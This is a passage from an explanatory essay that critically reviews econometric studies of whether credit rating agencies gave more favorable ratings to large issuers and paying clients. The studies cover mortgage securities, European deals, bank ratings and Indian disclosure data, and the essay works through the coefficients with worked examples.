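In the raw data, He and colleagues found that the median yield spread was consistently higher for large issuers, by about 18 basis points on average and more than 37 in 2004. The regressions then compare tranches with the same rating. For AAA tranches without issuer fixed effects, the coefficient on size is −1.23 and the coefficient on size × HOT is 9.8987. For an issuer with 10 percent of the market in 2006, the sum is

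−1.23 × 0.1 + 9.8987 × 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.123 + 0.2475 = 0.1245

The equation uses the logarithm of the yield spread, so 0.1245 means that the spread is about 12 percent higher than a very small issuer's, or 13 percent after an exact conversion. (The working paper prints 12.6 percent, apparently a small arithmetic error.) He and colleagues apply this increase to the average spread of 147 basis points and get 19 basis points, or $19,000 a year on a $10 million holding. That average includes lower-rated tranches, which usually pay more, so the increase on a typical AAA tranche was probably smaller.

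The same sum for 2000, when HOT was 5 percent, is

−1.23 × 0.1 + 9.8987 × 0.05 × 0.1 = −0.123 + 0.0495 = −0.0735

Here the large issuer pays about 7 percent less than the small one. The effect changes sign when HOT is about 12 percent. These estimates are consistent with investors having trusted large issuers at least as much as small ones until the boom, and then having become suspicious of large issuers. Averaged over all seven years, the effect of size on AAA yields is not statistically significant, so the result depends entirely on the difference between busy and quiet years.

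The table repeats the calculation for each version of the yield equation. The version in the last column adds controls for deal structure, the number of ratings and, below AAA, disagreement between agencies.

| Yield spread of an issuer with a 10% market share, relative to a very small issuer | 2000 | 2006 | 2006, with all controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA, without issuer fixed effects | −7% | +12% | +10% |
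| AAA, with issuer fixed effects | +5% | +10% | +6% |
| Lower-rated, without issuer fixed effects | −6% | +9% | +11% |
| Lower-rated, with issuer fixed effects | +6% | +17% | +17% |

With issuer fixed effects, the sign no longer changes, and large issuers pay more in both years. For AAA tranches, the increase between 2000 and 2006 shrinks from about 20 percentage points to 5. The smaller increase is statistically significant in the basic version, but not after He and colleagues add all their controls. They describe their yield results as robust to issuer fixed effects, which is accurate for lower-rated tranches but too strong for AAA ones.

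The evidence is stronger below AAA, which makes sense because a small favor there removes a larger part of the cushion, as in the hypothetical $100 million deal. But lower-rated tranches made up only about a tenth of the value of an average deal, so the most reliable estimates concern a small part of the market.

### Thin cushions or bad mortgages

In the yield equation, each additional 10 points of AAA share raised the yield spread on AAA tranches by about 7 percent. Large issuers' AAA share was only 1.5 to 2 points higher, which would raise their spreads by little more than 1 percent. Thinner cushions, one favor that large issuers might have received, therefore account for only a small part of the 12 percent difference in 2006.

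He and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because adding the AAA share to the equation barely changes the effect of size. They attribute the higher yields mainly to worse mortgages in large issuers' deals. On this reading, agencies accepted ordinary cushions from large issuers when their worse mortgages required thicker ones.

This could have happened in two ways. An agency might have recognized the bad mortgages and let them pass because the issuer was important. Or its model might have failed to detect them, in which case a small issuer with the same mortgages would have got the same rating. Only the first is a rating favor. Yields are not evidence for one over the other, because investors would ask for more interest in both cases.

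### Price falls to April 2009

Prices of mortgage securities stayed roughly flat until early 2007 and then fell sharply. For tranches from the boom years 2004 to 2006, the median price fall by April 2009 was 54 percent for large issuers and 37 percent for small ones. Among AAA tranches, the gap was 15 percentage points, according to the 2010 companion paper by He and colleagues.

The regressions control for each tranche's rating and other characteristics. For AAA tranches in 2006, the sum is

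0.296 × 0.1 − 5.26 × 0.25 × 0.1 = −0.102

so prices fell about 10 percentage points more for an issuer with 10 percent of the market than for a very small one. The table gives the equivalent figures for the other versions.

| Additional price fall for 2006 tranches, 10% market share | Without issuer fixed effects | With issuer fixed effects |
|---|---|---|
| AAA | 10 points | 2 points, not significant |
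| Lower-rated | 11 points | 19 points |

As with yields, the evidence for lower-rated tranches still holds in the stricter comparison with fixed effects, but the evidence for AAA tranches is much weaker. In that comparison, there is no reliable sign that an issuer's AAA tranches did worse because its market share had grown.

He and colleagues also tested whether investors had anticipated the losses. If they had, adding the initial yield to the equation should reduce the effect of size. The effect falls from about 9 points to 6 for AAA tranches in 2006, in the version without fixed effects, and changes little for lower-rated tranches. This suggests that investors anticipated at most part of the difference.

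An investor who earned an extra 19 basis points a year for 5.6 years, the average life of a tranche, would collect about 1 percent of the amount invested. The extra price fall was about 10 percent. The extra interest would therefore have been roughly fair compensation if investors thought the chance of such a crash was about one in ten. If they thought it was more likely, they were charging too little.

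April 2009 was a bad time to measure the securities' value, because it was close to the worst of the crisis and many holders needed cash. The price data also came from dealers' quotes, and many of the securities rarely traded. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) instead adds up what mortgage securities paid until the end of 2013. AAA securities had lost an average of only 2.3 percent by then, and the AAA subprime group had done particularly well. Losses were much larger below AAA, and investors in some groups of securities lost almost everything.

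Ospina and Uhlig accept that the AAA losses were many times what investors should expect from that rating, but they consider the misrating modest. Their findings suggest that the 2009 prices exaggerated how bad the AAA tranches were. The comparison between large and small issuers may still hold, because a panic that reduced all prices equally would leave the gap between the two groups unchanged. The gap would be misleading if the panic hit large issuers' securities harder, and it might have, because so many of those companies were failing at the time.

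### Weak companies behind the deals

The six largest issuers of 2006 were Countrywide, General Motors, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, IndyMac and Washington Mutual. Jie He and colleagues count all six as failures in the crisis that followed, although buyers or the government rescued some of them. Citigroup, the ninth largest, needed a large injection of government capital.

An issuer's financial weakness can reduce the value of its securities even if the rating is fair. Issuers sometimes support a struggling deal when they have no legal duty to, to protect their reputation and sell more deals. A company close to bankruptcy cannot offer that support. Investors may therefore have charged large issuers more because they doubted the companies rather than the ratings on their deals.

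He and colleagues control for the issuer's own credit rating when it sold the deal. During the boom, large issuers had slightly worse ratings on average than small ones, but both averages were close to A. In the fixed-effects regression for AAA yield spreads, a drop of one full letter in the issuer's rating raised the spread by about 7 percent, so investors seemed to care about the issuer's finances. The effect of issuer size remained after this adjustment.

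The control depends on how well those ratings measured the companies' health. Several of the largest issuers were insolvent or close to it within two years, although an A rating is supposed to mean that an issuer is fairly safe. If investors had doubts that the ratings did not reflect, some of the effect of issuer weakness would still appear as an effect of size. The problem is greater for the price test, because by April 2009 investors knew which companies had failed.

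### Ratings shopping, complexity and capital rules

Issuers could consult several agencies and publish only the ratings they liked, a practice called ratings shopping. Published ratings could therefore be too high even if every agency was honest. If large issuers shopped more often, investors would have had reason to distrust the ratings on their securities more.

The table compares large and small issuers during the boom on this and several other points.

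| 2004–2006 | Small issuers | Large issuers |
|---|---|---|
| Tranches with only one rating | 15% | 22% |
| Tranches with all three ratings | 22% | 12% |
| Tranches on which agencies disagreed, where there were at least two ratings | 21% | 14% |
| Average number of tranches per deal | 15.8 | 18.0 |
| Mortgages from Arizona, California, Florida and Nevada | 45% | 47% |
| Same company made the loans and collected the payments, where known | 43% | 73% |

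Large issuers published fewer ratings, and those ratings agreed more often, as one would expect if the issuers had dropped pessimistic ones. Investors seemed aware that this could happen. Below AAA, tranches with one rating had yield spreads about 7 percent higher than tranches with three, and disagreement between agencies raised spreads by about 10 percent. When He and colleagues control for the number of ratings and for disagreement, the effect of issuer size hardly changes.

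Those controls count only the ratings that issuers published. A deal would therefore show no sign of ratings shopping if its issuer had consulted all three agencies, played them off against each other, and published three identical ratings.

*Does the Market Understand Rating Shopping?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2016), a later paper by the same economists, supports the idea that shopping mattered below AAA. It found that tranches with a single rating suffered higher losses than tranches with several, and that yields predicted losses only on the single-rated tranches. At AAA, however, 93 percent of tranches had two or three AAA ratings, and the agencies agreed 97 percent of the time. He, Qian and Strahan suggest that agencies were catering to investors who could not buy a tranche unless it had more than one AAA rating. Such catering would inflate ratings for small issuers too, so it would not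 specifically favor large ones.

Complexity is another possible explanation, since large issuers divided their deals into more tranches, and investors may have asked for more interest simply because such deals were hard to understand. In the AAA yield equation, He and colleagues found that doubling the number of tranches raised the spread by a little more than 10 percent. Controlling for the number of tranches did not remove the effect of issuer size. However, the number of tranches is a crude measure of complexity, because two deals with 15 tranches can have very different rules for dividing the payments.

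He and colleagues also control for whether the same company made the loans and collected the payments. This arrangement was much more common among large issuers, and it raised yields on AAA tranches. They suggest that an outside company might refuse to collect payments on a deal with a high risk of default, so its involvement gave investors some reassurance.

Capital rules gave banks and savings institutions their own reason to turn mortgages into securities. In July 2004 American regulators exempted them from an accounting rule that had forced most securitized assets back onto their balance sheets. They could then hold these assets in separate vehicles, financed by short-term borrowing, without holding capital against them. The market for that borrowing grew from about $600 billion to $1.2 trillion by the summer of 2007.

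AAA securities from banks and thrifts had yields 10 to 15 percent higher after the July 2004 exemption, and the increase was somewhat larger for lower-rated securities. Investors may have suspected these companies of securitizing whatever they could. When Jie He and colleagues control for the type of company and for the exemption, the effect of issuer size is again about the same. General Motors and several of the investment banks were not subject to these rules, so the rules are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

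### Banks that used up their own reputation

The controls for collateral are the least satisfactory. They cover the share of mortgages from four states with extreme housing booms, the spread of mortgages across states, and the expected time to repayment. Large issuers' mortgages looked only slightly riskier on these measures, so most of the supposed difference in quality must lie in things the study could not measure.

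Large issuers might have sold worse mortgages even if the rating agencies were not lenient. *Do Banks Always Protect Their Reputation?* (Griffin, Lowery and Saretto, 2014) examined underwriters, the banks that arrange securities and sell them to investors, across more than 14,000 deals from 2000 to 2010, backed by $10.1 trillion in assets. Securities from the most reputable banks consistently performed worse than those from less reputable ones.

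Griffin and colleagues argue that a bank with a good name can sell poor securities at good prices for years, because the quality of a complex security may not become clear until the next downturn. They also found that the most reputable banks sold more securities after insiders could see warning signs in early 2007. They suggest that these banks expected the market to end soon and saw little reason to keep protecting their reputations.

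This could explain why large issuers' securities lost more value, but it fits the yields less well. If investors had trusted the most prominent names, they should have accepted lower yields from them, but during the boom they demanded higher yields from large issuers. However, reputation and market share are different measures, and the two groups of banks only partly overlap. He and colleagues also looked at lead underwriters and found that the link with performance came mostly through issuers, but they did not publish the estimates.

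### Risks that ratings do not measure

Efing and Hau raise a more basic objection to the yield test. A rating measures how likely a security is to default, but investors also care about when it defaults. Two securities may have the same chance of default, but one might fail at any time and the other only in a severe recession, when investors are also losing money on their other investments. Investors will demand more interest on the second, even though both deserve the same rating.

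If large issuers' deals were more exposed to a national crash, investors would have demanded higher yields even if the agencies had not favored those issuers. The deals' prices would also have fallen further after 2007, when such a crash occurred. This objection applies to both market tests but not to the comparison of AAA shares. Efing and Hau criticize that comparison, made in the companion paper, for lacking controls for mortgage quality and for other protection built into the deals.

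Some evidence suggests that investors thought this way. In the equations without fixed effects, He and colleagues found higher yields on AAA tranches whose mortgages came from a wider spread of states. A local slump would do little damage to such a pool, so its AAA tranche would lose money mainly if house prices fell across the country. They control for geographic spread, which addresses part of the objection, but two pools with the same spread can still react very differently to a recession.

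He and colleagues stated their conclusions slightly more cautiously over time. In July 2011 they concluded that large issuers received more favorable ratings. By October they wrote that the patterns "suggest that investors priced the risk" of more inflated ratings for large issuers. The October wording is easier to defend because yields are evidence of what investors believed about the agencies, and only indirect evidence of what the agencies did. The draft abstract of the companion paper referred to "unduly favorable ratings", but they dropped the word "unduly" in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2011.

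The study also lacks data on the fees that individual mortgage issuers paid to each agency. He and colleagues used market share to represent an issuer's importance, so they could not test whether Moody's was more lenient than Fitch toward an issuer that brought Moody's more work. Efing and Hau could make that comparison with their measure of shared business.

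## The business each issuer brought to each agency, 1999–2011

Efing and Hau measured how much business each issuer gave each agency and compared how different agencies treated the same issuer, in mostly European deals sold between 1999 and 2011. They found that issuers got better ratings from the agencies they gave more business to, especially during the boom and on complex deals. It is less clear whether the business caused the better ratings, because an issuer may choose an agency that already rates its deals generously.

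### One bank, three agencies

The table shows the total value of securities that five banks had each agency rate over the 13 years.

| Issuer | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Bank of Scotland | $191bn | $164bn | $164bn |
| Bank of America | $136bn | $157bn | $89bn |
| Rabobank | $105bn | $32bn | $21bn |
| Nationwide Building Society | $52bn | $52bn | $52bn |
| Deutsche Bank | $25bn | $67bn | $22bn |

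Bank of America brought S&P 76 percent more business than it brought Fitch. If S&P also gave the bank's deals better ratings than Fitch did, the bank's size or reputation could not explain the difference, because both agencies were rating the same bank. Nationwide brought the same amount of business to all three agencies, so the same comparison is not possible for Nationwide.

The amount of business an issuer brings differs between agencies as well as over time, so issuer fixed effects leave more variation to study here than they did for He and colleagues.

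For each deal, Efing and Hau measure shared business from six months before the sale to six months after it. The median is $3.6 billion, but a few very large relationships raise the average to $10.2 billion. The largest value is $120 billion.

This measures volume and does not adjust for the size of each agency. In the data used in Efing and Hau's 2013 working paper, S&P produced 40 percent of the ratings, Moody's 36 percent and Fitch 24 percent, so $10 billion of business probably mattered more to Fitch than to S&P. The measure also leaves out other fees, such as those a bank pays for ratings of its own debt. Other researchers have studied those fees separately.

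### A single rating for a whole deal

The data on a deal's mortgages or other loans cover the whole deal, so Efing and Hau combine the tranche ratings into a single "deal rating". The steps between grades are not equally important, so they cannot simply average the letter grades. Falling from AAA to AA costs an issuer almost nothing, but falling below BBB− is very expensive.

Efing and Hau first estimate how much extra interest investors demand for each rating, using floating-rate tranches that issuers sold at face value. They regress the yield spread on the rating, the tranche's size and life, the type and location of the loans, the currency, the date, and market interest rates. Where agencies disagreed, they use the lower of two ratings or the middle of three. Some of the results are below, given as extra interest compared with a AAA tranche.

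| Rating | Implied spread above AAA, in basis points |
|---|---|
| AA | 0.8 |
| AA− | 5.9 |
| A | 26.4 |
| A− | 28.2 |
| BBB+ | 71.8 |
| BBB | 78.0 |
| BBB− | 88.5 |
| Below BBB− | 260.9 |

They then multiply each tranche's implied spread by its share of the deal and add up the results:

deal rating = sum of (tranche's share of the deal × spread implied by its rating)

A lower number means better ratings. Take the earlier $100 million deal, with an $80 million AAA tranche, a $10 million BBB tranche and a $10 million B tranche. Suppose another agency gives the top and bottom tranches the same ratings but rates the middle one A.

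| Tranche | Share of deal | First agency | Contribution | Second agency | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 80% | AAA | 0 | AAA | 0 |
| Middle | 10% | BBB | 7.8 | A | 2.6 |
| Bottom | 10% | B | 26.1 | B | 26.1 |
| Deal rating | | | 33.9 | | 28.7 |

The second agency's deal rating is about 5 basis points better. The AAA share is 80 percent in both cases, so comparing only the AAA shares would not show the difference.

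The scale uses market prices, but the estimates do not depend much on them. Efing and Hau got similar results when they replaced the implied spreads with the capital that American life insurers must hold against each rating, which ranges from 0.4 to 30 percent.

Investors who suspected favors might have demanded more interest, which would have affected the scale. The 2013 working paper tests for this by adding the issuer's total securitization business to the interest-rate regression. Issuers with more business did not pay higher interest, even during the boom. This is hard to reconcile with the higher yields that He and colleagues found for large issuers, although their sample covered only American mortgage securities. Investors in the wider market may have missed the favors, or any favors may have been rare or small.

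### The deals and the controls for risk

Efing and Hau began with 7,255 deals from 949 issuers, but had complete risk data for only 672 deals from 157 issuers. Of these 672 deals, 620 were European and 52 North American. They included mortgage securities and securities backed by other assets, such as company loans. Each deal appears once for every agency that rated it, which gives 1,404 deal-agency pairs. The average deal was worth $2.1 billion and had about five tranches, far fewer than the deals in the study of American mortgages had.

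The risk data came from a Moody's database, and Moody's had rated 92 percent of the deals in the sample. The main results therefore provide little evidence about deals whose issuers did not choose Moody's.

The regression controls for several features of each deal:

- the fraction of the loans at least 90 days overdue nine months after the deal closed, which averaged 1.3 percent;
- any excess of the loans' value over the value of the securities;
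- the size of the cash reserve;
- the fraction of the deal with a guarantee against losses;
- the number of tranches.

It also adjusts for the type of asset, the country the loans came from and the date, and most versions include issuer fixed effects.

These controls are much better than those He and colleagues had, but imperfect. The agencies could not have known which loans would become overdue after they published their ratings, so if large clients' loans were worse in a way nobody could see at the time, an honest agency would look lenient. Nine months is also early, especially in a boom, when struggling borrowers can often refinance.

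### A third off the implied spread

The main equation is, in simplified form:

log of deal rating = β × log of shared business + controls

With issuer fixed effects, β is −0.285. One standard deviation of the logarithm of shared business is 1.44, which means multiplying the business by about 4.2. The effect is

−0.285 × 1.44 = −0.41

so the implied spread falls by 41 log points. Efing and Hau describe this as a 41 percent improvement, but that reading is only accurate for small changes. The exact factor is e^−0.41, or 0.66, so the fall is about 34 percent. On the average deal rating of 10 basis points, that is a reduction of 3 to 4 basis points.

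If investors accepted the ratings at face value, 3.4 basis points on an average deal would save the issuer about $700,000 a year. But the median deal rating was only 4 basis points, so a typical issuer would have saved much less. If Bank of America brought S&P 76 percent more business than Fitch in a given year, as it did over the whole period, S&P's deal rating would be about 15 percent lower than Fitch's.

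The table shows how the estimate changes with different controls.

| Version | Coefficient | Fall in implied spread when business is 4.2 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Without issuer fixed effects | −0.195 | 24% |
| With issuer fixed effects | −0.285 | 34% |
| With issuer fixed effects and deal size | −0.273 | 33% |
| Same, in a larger sample with incomplete risk data | −0.234 | 29% |

Adding issuer fixed effects strengthens the result, although in the study by He and colleagues it removed the effect of issuer size on the AAA share. Controlling for deal size barely changes the estimate. The control is included because one very large deal raises shared business by itself, and larger pools may be safer. The larger sample has 4,337 deals, but about 80 percent of its observations lack at least one measure of risk.

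The estimate is still imprecise, with a standard error of 0.083 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 16 to 48 percent for the fall in the implied spread. Shared business also predicts a larger AAA share. When shared business is 4.2 times as large, the part of the deal below AAA is about a quarter smaller.

Part of the link could come from how Efing and Hau treat missing ratings. If an agency rated only some of a deal's tranches, they give each unrated tranche an implied spread based on its position in the deal. An unrated tranche can therefore make that agency's deal rating worse, and it does not count towards the agency's shared business. If an agency regularly rated only some of an issuer's tranches, the two measures would be linked even without favors.

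### Larger effects in the boom and in complex deals

The favors were larger in the boom of 2004 to 2006, as Efing and Hau predicted. When business was 4.2 times as large, the implied spread was about 49 percent lower in those years (a coefficient of −0.468) and about 22 percent lower in most other years (−0.173). The coefficient for the crisis years 2007 and 2008 was not reliably different from the coefficient for ordinary years.

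The 2013 working paper found a significant effect only during the boom. It used a slightly different sample and definition of shared business, and also controlled for deal size. The evidence for favors outside the boom is therefore weaker than the published estimate alone suggests.

The effect also grew with the number of tranches, which Efing and Hau use to measure complexity. From their coefficients, the fall in the implied spread would be:

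| Number of tranches | Fall in implied spread when business is 4.2 times as large |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 27% |
| 8 | 51% |

This fits the theory that complexity encourages inflated ratings, but there may be a simpler explanation. A deal with many tranches usually has more ratings below AAA, so agencies have more opportunities to disagree.

The working paper also found a stronger effect at the risky end of the market. Among the tenth of deals with the worst ratings for their characteristics, the coefficient was −0.238, compared with −0.13 to −0.16 for other deals, although these estimates leave out issuer fixed effects. Issuers have more to gain from a favor at the risky end, since moving a tranche from BBB+ to A− saves 44 basis points, while moving it from A+ to AA− saves only 18.

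### Differences between the agencies

All three agencies gave better ratings to clients that brought them more business. When a client brings 4.2 times as much business, the implied spread is about 30 percent lower at Moody's (coefficient −0.245), 37 percent lower at S&P (−0.319) and 38 percent lower at Fitch (−0.328).

Within the range of the data, Efing and Hau's equation implies that S&P was as strict as Moody's for a client with roughly $1 billion of shared business, and Fitch was as strict as Moody's at roughly $3 billion. Each was stricter than Moody's with clients below that amount and more lenient with clients above it. Efing and Hau conclude that S&P and Fitch were stricter than Moody's apart from the favors they gave, but this relies on extending the equation to a client with almost no business, far outside the data.

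The ranking of the agencies is less reliable than the finding that all three showed the pattern. In the working paper, Fitch differed from Moody's but S&P did not. The results by asset type changed even more, with the effect larger for mortgage securities than for other asset-backed securities in the published version but smaller in the working paper. Neither difference is statistically significant.

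### The top tenth of clients

Efing and Hau also compare averages without a regression. For Moody's most important clients, the top tenth by shared business over the whole period, an average of 26 percent of each deal was rated below AAA, compared with 33 percent for all Moody's deals.

The figure for all deals includes the top clients, who brought 58 percent of them, so comparing the top clients with that figure understates the gap between them and other clients. The table compares the top tenth with the remaining clients, whose averages can be calculated from the published figures.

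| | Moody's | S&P | Fitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of deal below AAA, top tenth of clients | 26% | 28% | 20% |
| Part of deal below AAA, other clients | 43% | 45% | 29% |
| Loans seriously overdue, top tenth of clients | 1.4% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Loans seriously overdue, other clients | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.0% |

At all three agencies, the top clients' deals had smaller cushions against losses and fewer guarantees, even though more of their loans were overdue. If these clients had simply sold safer securities, one would expect fewer of their loans to be overdue.

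However, the comparison does not account for the type of loan, the country or the year. Large clients may have sold more ordinary home mortgages, which usually need thinner cushions than riskier company loans. The regression is better evidence because it adjusts for these differences. The figures for overdue loans also cover only a small part of the sample. For Moody's, they cover 622 of the 3,199 deals it rated.

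### Whether the business or the leniency came first

The main difficulty is reverse causation. An agency may favor a client because it brings a lot of business, but a client may also bring a lot of business because the agency rates it well.

Suppose Northfield, the hypothetical mortgage issuer, specializes in loans on which borrowers initially pay only interest. Agency A's model happens to produce favorable ratings for such loans, so Northfield notices and gives A most of its deals. Nobody at A has thought about fees, but in the data Northfield still gets its best ratings from the agency it gives the most work.

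Issuer fixed effects do not solve this problem, because they remove only what is constant about Northfield at every agency. Efing and Hau also try a separate control for each agency, which removes A's general leniency, and the result hardly changes. But A is lenient only about Northfield's kind of loan. Removing that leniency would require a separate control for each pairing of an issuer and an agency. The estimate would then show whether A rated Northfield better in years when Northfield brought it more work. None of the regressions printed in the article includes these controls.

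The timing of the business could help show whether the business or the generous rating came first. In a footnote, Efing and Hau report similar results when they measure shared business from a year before the deal to a year after it, over the following six months, or over the following year. The result therefore does not depend on one particular window, but none of these windows covers only business from before the rating. Business in the following year might reflect what an agency hoped to gain by being generous, or it might be an issuer's reward for that generosity, so these checks do not show which came first.

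A measure of earlier business would be more useful, which is why He and colleagues used the previous year's market share. It still would not be conclusive if A's model had treated Northfield's loans leniently for years, because the earlier business would also be a result of that leniency.

There is some evidence that issuers did choose agencies for their ratings. In the 2013 working paper, deals rated by only one agency had worse ratings than other deals in normal times but better ones in the boom, as would happen if issuers had begun dropping unfavorable ratings. This pattern also means reverse causation may have been strongest in 2004 to 2006, when the link between business and ratings was strongest.

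An agency might also lower its standards to win a client it does not yet have. In *Reputation and competition in the credit ratings market*, Baghai and Becker studied what happened when a procedural mistake shut S&P out of a large part of the American market for rating commercial mortgage securities, which are backed by loans on property such as offices and shops. The exclusion lasted more than a year. Afterwards, S&P gave higher ratings than its competitors to the same securities, which it had not done before, particularly for large deals and important issuers.

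In that case, S&P became lenient after losing business. The business it shared with important issuers would have been low just when it had most reason to please them, so Efing and Hau's method could miss such a favor or find it only after the clients returned. The leniency would then have come before the business, but S&P would still have had a commercial reason for it. Reverse causation is therefore a stronger objection to the claim that existing clients put pressure on agencies than to the claim that fees affect ratings.

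Chu and Rysman (2019), in *Competition and Strategic Incentives in the Market for Credit Ratings*, provided a test that uses only earlier deals. They also studied American commercial mortgage securities. They modeled the choice of agency as an auction in which each agency offers a rating and the issuer selects one or more. They found that agencies distorted ratings substantially in issuers' favor, though less after the crisis.

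In additional versions of the model, Chu and Rysman included each agency's share of the same bank's last three deals. If existing business led to leniency, an agency with a larger share should have offered better ratings on the next deal, but they found no such effect. In the version with all the tranches, the coefficients were between 0.002 and 0.018, with standard errors above 0.02. In the other versions, they were slightly negative.

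This result counts against a general rule that agencies reward existing clients, but it does not directly contradict Efing and Hau. A share of three deals does not measure the deals' value, so an agency that rated three small deals looks the same as one that rated three huge ones. Chu and Rysman also studied a different market, and they designed their model to examine competition between agencies rather than loyalty to particular clients.

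Their auction model also suggests why published ratings can hide leniency. Suppose one agency would accept a AAA share of 85 percent and another only 80 percent. An issuer that wants both ratings has to satisfy the stricter agency, so it makes the AAA tranche 80 percent of the deal. Both agencies then publish the same AAA rating, and the more lenient offer never appears in the data. Efing and Hau could detect the more lenient agency only if it also gave better ratings to the lower tranches.

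The evidence for a link between business and better ratings is stronger than the evidence for any one explanation of it. A more convincing test would use a change in business unrelated to ratings. For example, when two banks merge, an agency that worked mainly for one of them may suddenly have a much larger client.

### Better than whose rating

Even if business did cause the better ratings, Efing and Hau's method could not show that those ratings were too high. It compares clients with each other, not with the true risk of their securities. Suppose a deal deserves an implied spread of 12 basis points. An important client could get a rating one-third better than a minor client in any of these ways:

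| | Minor client | Important client |
|---|---|---|
| Agency is right about the minor client | 12 | 8 |
| Agency is too generous to both | 9 | 6 |
| Agency is too strict with the minor client | 18 | 12 |

The regression would give the same coefficient in all three cases, and it would show no effect if an agency were equally generous to every issuer. Efing and Hau acknowledge this and describe their results as "relative or differential rating favors".

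In their 2013 working paper, Efing and Hau argue that when agencies rate large issuers more favorably than smaller competitors with equally risky loans, the large issuers get cheaper financing, which helps them grow and makes the market more concentrated. This harm would occur even if the large issuers' ratings were correct and the smaller issuers' ratings were too strict.

To find out which ratings were wrong, a researcher would have to compare each tranche's rating with its lifetime losses. Efing and Hau use overdue loans only to adjust for risk, and their data on those loans come from the first year of each deal.

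## Paid for one service, lenient in another

Efing and Hau looked for favors in the same securities that earned the agency its fee. But a client may buy several services from an agency, and the agency could reward that business in one service with leniency in another. For example, a bank that sells mortgage securities also needs a rating for its own debt, and an agency could rate that debt generously to keep the securities business. The same could happen when an agency also sells consulting or owns a company that scores firms on something other than credit.

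### Securitization business and a bank's own rating

Hau, Langfield and Marques-Ibanez (2013) asked in *Bank ratings* whether agencies gave better credit ratings to banks that brought them securitization work. They collected 38,753 quarterly ratings that Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave 369 American and European banks from 1990 to 2011.

Banks rarely default, so Hau and colleagues needed another way to tell whether a rating was too high. They used the expected default frequency, an estimate that a division of Moody's calculates from a bank's share price and debts. Each quarter they ranked the banks from safest to riskiest by credit rating, and compared this with the ranking by expected default frequency two years later:

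rating error = (rank by default risk − rank by credit rating) ÷ (number of ratings − 1)

Suppose there are 301 ratings, and a bank is 60th by credit rating but 120th by default risk. Its error is (120 − 60) ÷ 300, or 0.2, and a positive error means the rating was too favorable. Using ranks avoids blaming the agencies for failing to foresee the financial crisis, because a crisis that doubled every bank's risk would leave the order unchanged.

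Hau and colleagues then added up, for each bank and agency, the securitizations that the bank had sold and the agency had rated. This total resembles Efing and Hau's measure of shared business, but it is a single figure for the whole period. Only 53 of the 369 banks were among the 200 largest issuers of such securities, and Hau and colleagues treated the rest as having no securitization business.

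An increase of two standard deviations in this business was associated with a rating about 10 places too high in a ranking of 100 banks. Large banks also had a general advantage. An increase of two standard deviations in size was worth 15 places, roughly the difference between A− and A, which saved a bank about 40 basis points in interest.

The 10 places correspond to a change of two standard deviations in the logarithm of a bank's securitization business. If the totals are in dollars, as their size suggests, that is the gap between a bank with no such business and one with about $180 million. Going from $180 million to $18 billion would add only about two more places, so the estimate depends mainly on the contrast between banks that securitized and banks that did not.

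This strengthens a criticism by the economist Isabel Schnabel, who pointed out in comments published with the article that Hau and colleagues did not control for a bank's total securitization. The agencies may have overrated every bank that did a lot of securitization because they underestimated its risk, not because they were favoring clients.

Correa (2012), in *Discussion of "Bank ratings"*, questioned the use of expected default frequencies as the benchmark. They follow the stock market from month to month, while ratings are not supposed to move with the ups and downs of the economy. Correa, an economist at the Federal Reserve, found that bank ratings agreed much more closely with risk estimates taken from bond prices and default insurance. He also suggested that banks with a lot of securitization business might have had more volatile share prices, which would make them look overrated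 in this study even if their lenders were fairly safe.

Both objections concern differences between banks, so comparing several agencies' ratings of the same bank would largely answer them. The bank's total securitization and share price are the same whichever agency rates it. Hau and colleagues report in a footnote that their result holds when they control for each bank, which amounts to this comparison, but they do not print the estimate. Even this comparison could not show whether the business came before the good ratings, because they match a bank's 1995 rating with a total that includes deals from 2006.

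### What an Indian disclosure rule revealed

Neither Efing and Hau nor Hau and colleagues knew what any client had actually paid. India's securities regulator made some of this information public in May 2010. Each year, a rating agency had to publish:

- its total income from ratings and from other services;
- for each issuer, the percentage of the issuer's payments that went on services other than ratings;
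- the names of rated issuers that, together with their associates, provided 10 percent or more of the revenue of the agency and its subsidiaries.

The rule also applied to the Indian businesses of the global agencies. S&P's parent owned 67 percent of CRISIL, the largest Indian agency, and Moody's owned half of its rival ICRA. Ratings brought in only 36 percent of CRISIL's revenue in 2013 and 54 percent of ICRA's. The rest came from work such as risk management advice, industry research and management consulting. Separate subsidiaries did this work, and internal barriers were meant to keep commercial interests away from the analysts who set ratings.

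*Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) uses the disclosures to test whether companies that bought these other services got better ratings. The required percentages show which companies bought them but not how much they paid. CRISIL also voluntarily disclosed each such client's share of its total revenue from 2010 to 2014, and ICRA disclosed similar figures for two years. Baghai and Becker could therefore calculate the amount in about three quarters of the cases where a company paid.

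The data cover 7,083 companies from 2010 to 2015, 473 of which bought other services at some point. The median payment was about 520,000 rupees a year, or roughly $7,600 at the exchange rate in the article.

### Several ratings of one company in one year

Companies that paid for other services had ratings about three notches better than other companies in the same industries. Most of this gap exists because the buyers were larger, more profitable and less indebted, not because they received favors. A purchase was involved in 31 percent of the observations with a AAA rating, compared with less than 1 percent of those below BBB−.

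Baghai and Becker removed this difference by comparing the ratings that several agencies gave the same company in the same year. For example, a cement company might have ratings from agencies A, B and C in 2012 but buy consulting only from A.

| | Agency A | Agency B | Agency C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sells the company consulting | Yes | No | No |
| Rating | AA− | A+ | A+ |
| Position on the scale (AAA = 1) | 4 | 5 | 5 |

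Agency A rates the company one notch better than B and C do. The company's profits, debts and prospects cannot explain this, because they are the same for all three agencies. But A might be generous to everyone. If A's ratings that year were also 0.4 notches better than those of B and C for companies that bought no consulting, only 0.6 notches could be due to the consulting.

The regression makes both adjustments at once:

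rating = α × paid for other services + company in that year + agency in that year

The second term removes the effect of everything about the company in that year, including things researchers cannot measure. The third removes the effect of an agency's general strictness or leniency in that year. α then measures how much better a company's rating was at an agency it paid for other services.

Baghai and Becker estimate the difference at 0.3 notches, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.17 to 0.43. Ratings usually move in whole notches, so this is about what would result if three in ten paying clients got one extra notch and the rest got none. The table shows the same estimate for different groups of companies.

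| Companies compared | Advantage at the agency paid for other services |
|---|---|
| All | 0.30 notches |
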